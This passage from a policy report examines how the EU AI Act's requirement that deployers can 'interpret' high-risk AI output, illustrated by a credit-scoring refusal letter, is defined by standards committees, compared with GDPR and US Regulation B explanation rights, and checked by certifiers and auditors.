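Part 2, on transparency, matters most for Article 13, but very little about it is public. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a project that follows European standards work, describes it in two sentences. The document will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. Including requirements helps certifiers, who cannot fail anyone on guidance alone. But a standard for every sector is unlikely to specify what a loan officer should be able to work out from a credit score. ETUC's newsletter notes that drafting projects are confidential, and the European Ombudsman's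 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness.

*Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* offers an idea of what such a standard could contain. This short *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025) paper starts from the observation that interpretation tools are often statistical estimators, with errors and assumptions of their own, and so need checking before anyone uses them to check an AI system. Under its proposal, a provider that recommends a tool would have to supply the following:

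- the purpose of the tool and a precise definition of what its output means
- an argument for how that information serves the purpose
- the assumptions the tool makes about the model and the data
- evidence of how accurate the information is, and of how well the tool serves its purpose
- instructions for using the tool, and an account of how it could fail

If the provider of the loan model supplied a feature attribution so that officers could reject faulty scores, it would first have to explain what "minus 30 for debts" means. If the figure is an average, the provider could not promise in the manual that clearing the debts would add 30 points. The provider would also have to report how often officers who use the tool reject faulty scores. A committee could adopt most of this list unchanged, but it would still have to decide how many faulty scores the officers may miss.

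In the meantime, a provider might consult DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), a German specification published in August. Following it may help the provider organise its evidence, but it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

### The new deadlines

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because of the missing standards. It did so in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was signed on 8 July 2026. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for credit scoring had been due to apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

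Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The same date applies to the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as sorting job applications and scoring exams. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that retrains its model every few months could therefore face a dispute over when retraining counts as a significant design change.

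The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The lender could reply that the article depends on the high-risk list, which has no effect until December 2027.

The transparency standard may not be ready in time. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal almost nine months after its public enquiry ended. At that pace, the enquiry on Part 2 would have to end by about mid-March 2027 for a citation by 2 December. The committee might be quicker if the draft passes its first vote, which EN 18286 failed. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing, and following these creates the same presumption. If neither is ready, the provider must still comply with Article 13 and will have to persuade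 a market surveillance authority that its reading of "interpret" is reasonable.

### Meaningful information about the logic

The applicant can use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) without waiting for the AI Act. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone.

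The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found its answer inadequate, and a dispute over how to enforce that ruling reached the Court of Justice.

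The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person concerned. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

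That suggestion resembles Woodward's what-if questions. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful, which ISO/IEC's definition of an explanation does not require. The Court did not require the lender to use a model that people can read, and it did not say how many what-if answers an applicant needs.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot set a blanket rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. This makes it harder for a lender to keep a model secret, although the applicant may never see the disputed details.

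The GDPR right is narrower than Article 86 in that it applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. A lender might try to avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal. The Court limited that tactic in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

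A third EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, deals with this situation directly. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's check of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and for a person to review the decision. This applies even if an officer made the final decision. The directive gives no test for whether an explanation is clear, either.

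### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either state the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

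The official commentary on Regulation B is more detailed than anything in the AI Act. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

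The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and names the factors on which she falls furthest short. The average can come from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or from all applicants. The choice of average can change which reasons the lender gives, as in this invented example.

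| Factor | The applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 100 | 130 (30 more) | 160 (60 more) |
| Debts | 80 | 120 (40 more) | 125 (45 more) |

The applicant's main problem is her debts if she is compared with people who barely passed, but her missed payments if she is compared with everyone. If the letter gives only one reason, the advice she gets will depend on the method, and both letters comply. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the pass mark, which favours the first method, but either is acceptable under the commentary.

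Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. The lender's complicated model has no such points because its inputs interact, so the lender would need an attribution method to produce comparable values. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but that similarity is hard to establish because explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, as Krishna and colleagues found.

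In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders may not use a complicated model if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest box on a sample form when the real reason was something else. Guidance is easier to change than a regulation, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, so lenders should check a circular's status before relying on it. Their duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

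### The refused applicant under each law

The letter to the applicant who scored 540 gave her debts as the reason, but the auditor found that the cause was her postcode. She would have scored 615 with a postcode across the river. Suppose each of the three laws applied to her in turn.

| Law | What the lender owes her | Does the debt letter comply? | A letter that would be more likely to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
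| AI Act, Article 86 | Clear and meaningful explanations of the model's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not, since it does not mention the model and gives a reason that did not affect the score | "A computer model gave you 540 and we refuse anyone below 600. Your postcode lowered your score the most." |
| GDPR, as the Court read it | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | No | "With the same finances and a postcode across the river, you would have scored 615 and we would have approved you." |
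| US Regulation B | Specific principal reasons, taken from factors the lender actually considered | No, because it leaves out the principal reason | "Location of your home." |

The lender has the most room for argument under Article 86. It could say that "the main elements of the decision" were only her score of 540 and the pass mark of 600. American law expressly rules out that answer. A European court might reject it too, because it gives her little basis for exercising her rights, but no judgment has yet settled the point for Article 86 as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did for the GDPR.

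The American letter is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can rerun the model, rank the factors and compare them with the letter. But the applicant could not learn from four words about the location of her home whether moving across the river would change the result, or whether a larger deposit could make up for her address. She can learn the effect of moving from the Court's version, and a certifier could use the what-if test to check how much she understood. That answer may be of little use to her, since few people would move house for a loan. It would be more useful to a regulator, who could ask why the lender scores postcodes at all.

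She could not have discovered the problem from the debt letter, so all three laws depend on someone with access to the model checking whether the reasons are true. A one-page scorecard would make that check easy, and might let her do it herself, but none of the laws requires the lender to use one.

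## Who writes the definition?

The AI Act does not define "interpret", so the working definition will probably come from JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write Europe's AI standards. Its experts will in effect decide what a loan officer must be able to do with a score of 560.

### How a committee adopts a definition

In the main standards bodies, the people who draft a text and the members who approve it are not necessarily the same.

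| | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Experts chosen by national standards bodies | Experts chosen by national standards bodies, joined by some groups that the EU funds | Individuals who join a working group, or companies in some projects |
| Who votes at the end | National bodies | National bodies | A ballot group, balanced so that no one type of interest dominates |
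| What it takes to pass | Two thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Enough members in favour, representing enough of the population | Three quarters of the group return a ballot, and three quarters of those voting yes or no approve |
| What outsiders can usually read | The finished text, for a fee | The draft during a public enquiry and the finished text, usually for a fee | The finished text, usually for a fee, though IEEE 7001 is free |

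All three bodies aim for consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on important issues from any important group concerned. It does not have to be unanimous.

This procedure tends to favour vague definitions. Suppose one expert proposes that a loan model is interpretable if 70 of 100 loan officers can spot a faulty score, and another proposes that officers should receive "appropriate information". Every company whose product might fail the first test has a reason to oppose it, while hardly anyone has a reason to keep opposing the second proposal. But the drafting rules forbid subjective phrases like "appropriate information" in requirements, so the committee may then settle on a list of documents that the provider must supply.

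Companies can also influence a definition by having a policy ready before drafting begins. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standard-setting. He says that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can frame the discussion. A developer whose product already displays a feature attribution would naturally propose that interpretable systems display one.

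An applicant who wants a different definition has to join her national standards body, usually for a fee, and ask for a place in its delegation. A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch.

### Interpretable to whom, and how well

Suppose JTC 21 decides that loan officers can interpret a score if they know how many applicants with that score fail to repay. A provider could then comply by including one table in the manual. The definition would suit Article 13, which is about deployers, but it wouldn't help a refused applicant. She never sees the manual, and even if she did, it wouldn't tell her that her postcode counted against her. She has a separate right to an explanation under Article 86, but the lender can only pass on what it knows, and this definition wouldn't require the provider to tell the lender more than the table does.

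The committee also has to decide how well people must understand. Suppose a lender tests two versions of its refusal letter on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are not fluent in the letter's language.

| | Fluent readers who understand | Other readers who understand | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short technical letter | 720 of 900 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 76% |
| Longer plain letter | 630 of 900 (70%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 69.5% |

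A standard that required 75% overall would pass only the technical letter, while one that required 60% in each group would pass only the plain letter. Experts can and should measure these percentages, but two experts who agreed on every figure could still disagree about whether reaching another 90 fluent readers matters more than reaching another 25 who struggle. Statisticians have no more authority than the applicants to decide whose understanding counts more.

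Many other choices in a standard are technical. Most applicants would be glad to defer to an expert on whether an attribution of minus 45 is an average and whether the tester's altered applications resemble real ones.

### Should technical committees make value choices?

The EU's system for product standards was meant to avoid this problem. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, explains that lawmakers are supposed to settle the political questions and leave the technical ones to standards bodies. An EU law on boats, for example, sets the maximum noise in decibels, so engineers only have to work out how to stay within that limit.

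The AI Act has no interpretability requirement equivalent to the decibel limit. When the Act was still a proposal, Galvagna argued that its vague requirements would leave political decisions to committees without the expertise or legitimacy to make them. Galvagna also expected JTC 21 to avoid some of these questions or answer them inadequately, and to write standards mainly about procedures and documents. Galvagna acknowledged that the evidence was limited, because the committee's members were hard to identify and only a few experts gave interviews. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than on a specific outcome, and that this makes an outcome harder to enforce.

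In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) describe three ways a standards committee can handle words such as "fairness" and "transparency". First, it can answer the moral questions itself, although the public never chose it to do so. Second, it can write down an existing consensus, which they found to be the usual practice of one major standards body. They object that this creates a false sense of safety, because the consensus may be wrong and, where none exists, the standard leaves developers or users to decide what the word requires. The third way, which they prefer, is to require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use can make the moral decision with proper information.

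Under the proposal, the lender might publish how many applicants in each group understood each letter, without setting a pass mark. A local regulator or consumer group could then object to the technical letter. This is a good way to expose the choice, but someone would still have to set a pass mark for the certifier, and a refused applicant may have no other lender to choose.

The best argument for technical committees is that a well-meant definition can fail for reasons only a specialist would notice, as when a surrogate that approved everyone met the fidelity threshold. International committees can also give a developer one definition to use in many countries. Speed is a weaker argument here. The EU moved technical detail out of legislation partly because lawmaking was too slow for industry, but CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI standards.

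The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, though internationally accepted, could not serve as the AI Act's standard for quality management. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender's risk of losing money on a loan, for example, differs from an applicant's risk of being unfairly refused. A definition of interpretability could have the same flaw if it required only that the lender understand the system well enough to protect itself.

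### Who is on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched for people who said online that they took part. It found 143. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate experts represented European companies, but the group also found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

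The pattern is similar in some of the national bodies that choose the experts. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, the campaign group put the share representing corporate interests at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. The UK figure is relevant because the British standards body stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit.

The 55% may not hold for all of JTC 21. The Commission said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including everyone the group had found, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. But the Commission accepted at the time that industry made up the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

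A year later, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The results are on a closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or who counted as independent. That category could matter a great deal, because counting the campaign group's 24 consultants as independents would reduce the business share of its sample from 55% to 38%.

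Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives such organisations grants averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but this money has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery.

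A large company can send people through several national delegations at once. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". This is one person's account, but a former representative of a European consumer organisation also described experts from the same company defending each other's comments across national delegations. If this is common, it undermines the committee's test for consensus, because supporters from seven countries may represent a single interest. Consultants make the problem harder to detect because they do not have to say publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

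The Commission argues in its defence that the work needs people who build AI systems and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but they justify including developers on the committee more than letting them outnumber everyone else. Developers know best what an explanation tool can do, but they have no special insight into how many applicants can acceptably misunderstand it, and their employers would have to pay to meet a strict limit.

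### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. Among other things, she asked how the Commission could deny responsibility for the standards or the way they were written, when the EU Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that it must monitor the work in detail. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it accepts responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the finished standards. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21. They attend meetings and advise on the law, but they cannot vote and do not draft the standards. The Commission says it has no power to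 interfere in technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements.

The Commission can refuse a finished standard. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then available and found problems with their scope, structure and how detailed their requirements were. For the final review, they will use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests and avoid interpreting legal requirements.

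These criteria conflict when applied to a word like "interpret". A committee can't write a reproducible test of whether officers can interpret a score without deciding what interpreting it involves. The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than a company's competence. A test with planted errors might violate this, because the result depends partly on how well the lender trained its officers. The committee could reduce this problem by having the provider test the system with a standard sample of officers who have received specified training.

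The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November 2026, in which Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their standards was meaningful and substantive, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested ways to do so.

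The decision should reassure anyone worried that the Commission would approve the standards without reading them. It does not show that JTC 21 is balanced, because the inquiry was into the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Officials who review the standards carefully still won't know which reasonable definitions the committee rejected unless they attended the meeting.

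### Access to the text

The public has a stronger right to see the finished definition than to see how a committee reached it. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly about toys, and it refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (case C-588/21 P) that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure.

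The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. On that reading, it must now disclose EN 18286, cited in October 2026, to anyone who asks. Drafts, minutes and participant lists stay closed to the public. The Commission says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also apply to agendas, minutes and participant lists.

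The public enquiry is an exception, since anyone may comment on a draft through a national standards body. But DIN charges about €105 for the draft on human oversight, a cost that a refused applicant or a small debt charity might notice, though a software company hardly would. By the time the applicant can read the definition for free, it already has legal effect. Governments and the European Parliament can still formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, but the applicant can't start that procedure.

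The code of conduct for JTC 21 members bars them from revealing other participants' identities or affiliations without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. There is a reasonable case for letting experts change their minds in private, but it does not justify hiding who employs them. CEN and CENELEC would lose no sales by publishing affiliations.

### Other ways to decide

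The Commission could write the definition itself, in common specifications. Galvagna recommended them for concerns about safety and fundamental rights that the standards do not address. Representatives of the member states would vote on the text, and anyone could read it for free, so responsibility for the value choice would be clearer. The Commission would still need engineers to design the tests, and companies could lobby it as they lobby committees. In February 2026 it said it had no plans for common specifications under the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It has been more willing to use them elsewhere. In a staff paper, the European Commission (2025) supported a proposal to amend seven other regulations, including those on machinery and batteries, "as regards digitalisation and common specifications".

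Guidance from a regulator would be quicker, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue some to fill the gaps left by late standards. The guidance could include worked examples, such as a manual that explains a score of 560 but gives officers no way to tell when a score is wrong. The official commentary on America's Regulation B gives good examples of this kind for refusal letters. Unlike common specifications, guidance would not create a presumption of compliance, and a regulator could easily withdraw it.

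Galvagna also suggested that a public benchmarking institute could address the questions that JTC 21 avoids. For credit scoring, it might keep a secret set of applications with planted errors and publish how many errors officers caught with each product. Lenders could then compare products by how well people perform with them. The institute would be less useful for settling the definition. Its staff would have to choose the tasks and the pass mark, and they would face the same objection as the committee unless someone with more authority gave them instructions.

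Panels of affected people could supply those instructions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each of which brought 18 members of the public together for five days. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems with ones that could explain themselves better. They preferred accuracy in medical cases. In the other cases they valued explanations at least as much, partly because people could learn from them and do better next time. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a continent, but the juries show that people without technical training can weigh this trade-off and reach different answers for different uses, which is hard to do in a standard written for every sector.

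For credit scoring, a panel of recent applicants could decide who must understand the decision and how many of them may fail to. JTC 21 could then write the test and report what it would cost. This would restore the division of labour in the law on boats, where lawmakers set the noise limit and engineers meet it. The Commission or Parliament would have to approve the panel's answer, because neither the panel nor JTC 21 has legal authority over lenders.

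A less ambitious reform would change the committees. In 2026 the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation. KAN (2025), a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, had already welcomed several measures the Commission was considering. They included a guaranteed minimum level of participation for affected groups in committees the EU helps fund, stronger voting rights for those groups, and more openness about who takes part. KAN also called for free participation and free access to documents.

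Voting rights would probably make the most difference. ANEC can already argue in every working group that applicants should be able to understand their rejection letters, but it has no vote when the national bodies decide whether to adopt the standard.

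## Who checks a system, and what must they know?

JTC 21 can write a requirement for interpretable loan models, but someone else has to decide whether a system complies. To do so, that person reads the provider's file and compares the refusal letters with the model. For credit scoring in the EU, that person will normally be an employee of the company that built the model.

### When providers check themselves

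Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes a procedure called internal control for most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, hiring and the marking of exams. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then uses its own technical documentation to check the AI system, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

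The engineers who chose a feature attribution method may therefore also decide whether loan officers can interpret it. They have looked at its charts every day for a year, so the charts probably seem clear to them. The procedure does not include testing a chart with a loan officer, or changing the stated reason for a refusal in the application and rerunning the model to see whether the result changes.

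According to a recital to the Act, limiting outside assessment in this way is suitable for "an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while the risks here are of a different kind. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to credit scoring, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. An extension could take years, because few organisations will train reviewers for work that the law does not yet require.

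A provider that approves a bad system takes a risk. The authorities can demand its documentation, test the system and order it off the market. Fines for breaking a provider's obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the authorities usually act once a system is in use, and they need some reason to look. The applicant who scored 540 has the right to complain to them, but her letter gives her no reason to complain, because the debts it cites are real.

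### When the law requires an outsider

A notified body is an organisation that a member state designates to assess products or systems against EU law. Of the systems on the high-risk list, only biometric ones, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, can require this assessment. Their providers may still assess themselves if they have followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the Act's requirements. If no such standard or specification is available, or the provider has followed only part of one, the provider must go to a notified body.

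The emotion-recognition system that Autischer and colleagues assessed belongs to this group. They concluded that an assessment catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards. The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, does not settle whether a system is transparent or accurate enough. If the high-risk rules applied today, a commercial provider of the system would therefore have to pay a notified body, even if it had filled in the catalogue carefully.

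AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. The amendment adopted by the European Parliament and Council in 2026 clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. A manufacturer whose product law allows self-assessment may still self-assess, but only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Those standards are still missing, so the option is mostly unusable for now.

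The amendment also deals with the supply of assessors. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices, for example, may also assess the AI in them if the authority responsible for those bodies has checked their independence and competence against parts of the Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, and can often use a single application for both laws. According to a recital, their interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect in August 2028, so it would mostly help manufacturers who want an early certificate.

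The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires for some systems built by the developers of general-purpose models or built into very large online platforms. It must delegate the work to notified bodies.

Each body applies for designation under a list of codes that the amendment added to the Act. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric uses and eight to technologies, such as systems that process images or structured data. None refers to a type of requirement. A body with the codes for emotion recognition and images can therefore assess everything the Act requires of an emotion recognition system that processes images, including whether its users can interpret the output. A provider cannot use the codes to find a body that is particularly good at judging explanations.

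The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. A year later, the amendment postponing the high-risk rules still cited delays in setting up national conformity assessment as one reason. Providers can look up designated bodies and their codes in NANDO, the Commission's public database.

### What certifiers have to know

Different international standards apply to certifiers depending on what they certify. Three of these standards apply in any industry, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems.

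| Rules | What they cover | Knowledge they demand | Do they require knowledge of interpretability methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services | Whatever competence the particular product calls for | No |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifying AI management systems | Auditing, AI and the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 | Not to the point of testing an explanation |
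| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifying persons | Whatever an analysis of the job shows that it needs | Only if the job analysis includes them |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies | The relevant types of AI, data, computing and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Not by name, though the requirements include Articles 13 and 14 |

The rules on independence are fairly detailed. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the person who evaluates a product may not also decide whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recommends that an auditor who has advised a company wait at least two years before auditing it. The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also forbids the body from offering consultancy that could compromise its judgement.

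Competence is harder to specify. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to electric cables and cheese as well as software, so it leaves the certifier to determine what its staff must know for each kind of product. If a standard required the loan model to name three inputs for every refusal, a certifier could decide that its reviewers need only know how to check that each letter lists three. An accreditation body should object, since its assessors inspect the certifier's files and watch its staff at work, but the assessors would need to understand feature attributions themselves to recognize the problem.

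Article 31 comes closest to requiring the right knowledge. A notified body must always have staff available who have experience with the relevant AI systems and the Act's requirements, which include enabling people to interpret a system's output. But until a standard defines "interpret", a national authority cannot easily tell whether a reviewer knows enough about it. Two authorities could both follow the Act and still designate bodies with very different skills.

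ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, would fill part of the gap. It requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed and to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. A certifier that sent the loan model to such a laboratory would have grounds to ask the laboratory how often its attribution tool identifies the wrong main reason, a kind of question that certifiers of management systems rarely have to answer.

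### What credential holders have shown

Individual auditors can also earn credentials. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit, and the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers the AI Governance Professional. IEEE trains assessors for its CertifAIEd ethics programme. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, certifies people to audit against them.

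| Credential | Syllabus | Examination | Experience required | How a holder can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | 90 multiple-choice questions | An existing audit qualification, such as ISACA's own CISA | Breaching the code of ethics, or not keeping up training and fees |
| IAPP, AI Governance Professional | Foundations of AI governance, relevant law, governing development, governing use | 100 multiple-choice questions | None | Breaching the IAPP's rules, or not keeping up training |
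| IEEE CertifAIEd | Transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias, privacy | A test after a training course | About a year of working with AI systems | Not renewing it after three years |
| ForHumanity auditor | ForHumanity's criteria for particular laws and uses | A test for each set of criteria | Completion of its courses | Breaching the code of ethics |

ISACA's credential is the strongest evidence of auditing experience. CISA normally requires five years of relevant work, although study can replace up to three of them. Its holders know how to sample records, document evidence and follow up a suspicious answer, which would help with the lender's refusal letters. The IAPP's credential shows knowledge of law and company procedures, and the IAPP does not present it as an audit licence. IEEE's syllabus is the closest to interpretability, because transparency is one of its four areas. ForHumanity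 tries to write criteria that an auditor can answer with yes or no, which should make auditors more likely to agree.

Holding any of these credentials is weak evidence that someone can judge explanations well. A multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows what Shapley values are, but not whether she would notice a false reason in a fluent letter. Familiarity with the tools is not enough either. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists with a tutorial in front of them noticed fewer than half of the problems planted in a model.

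A practical examination would be better evidence. The examiner could give each candidate a working copy of the loan model and 20 refusal letters, ten of which give a reason that made no difference to the score. To pass, the candidate would have to reject at least nine of the false letters and accept at least nine of the true ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each letter would pass about once in 8,700 attempts, and someone who rejected every letter would always fail. The letters should include a few hard cases, such as two inputs that lower the score only in combination.

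Like the examinations, the rules for revoking a credential don't measure how well an auditor detects false explanations. She can lose her title for dishonesty or for skipping her annual training, but no association routinely reruns the models she approved to see how many false explanations she missed. If she is honest and keeps up her training, she could be bad at detecting them for her whole career and still keep her title.

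### The UK's plan for a profession

The British government wants to make AI assurance a recognised profession. Assurance means checking AI systems and reporting on whether they can be trusted. In September 2025 the government's technology department published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The department estimated that over 500 companies in the UK already sold assurance services, and worried about uneven quality, a shortage of skills and assurers' limited access to information about the systems they assess.

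The department considered certifying or registering individual assurers, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms they work for. It thought starting with individuals was the most promising because the technical standards needed for the other two were still immature. It planned to convene a consortium to draw up a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information assurers need, as the basis for a certification or registration scheme. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques, with the first round of applications scheduled for spring 2026.

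Starting with people is sensible if nobody yet agrees on the tests, because a good reviewer can handle cases that a checklist doesn't cover. But the consortium still has to decide what a reviewer of explanations should be able to do, and it may be tempted to copy existing syllabuses. Its work on access to information could matter more than the code of ethics, because even if the code requires assurers to insist on seeing the model, a lender that doesn't want to show it can hire someone less insistent. The plan does not propose a law that would reserve the work for registered assurers or require companies to open their systems to them.

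### Powers that a reviewer needs

A reviewer's access can matter more than her qualifications. An auditor given only the lender's file would reasonably approve the debt letter, because it matches the written policy. If she were allowed to run the model, she could discover the postcode's effect in a minute. If she also had the training data, she might find out why the model penalises that postcode, perhaps because the lender's staff used to turn down applicants who lived there.

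She also needs records of real decisions, because the provider could give her a model that behaves better than the deployed one. She should check that the model she received reproduces the scores on the letters sent to applicants.

The AI Act gives notified bodies much of this access. They get full access to the data used to train and test a system where it is relevant and necessary. If they find the provider's tests unconvincing, they must run their own. They can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. The right to run tests is more useful than access to parameters for checking a refusal letter, because the auditor found the postcode problem without needing to look at the parameters.

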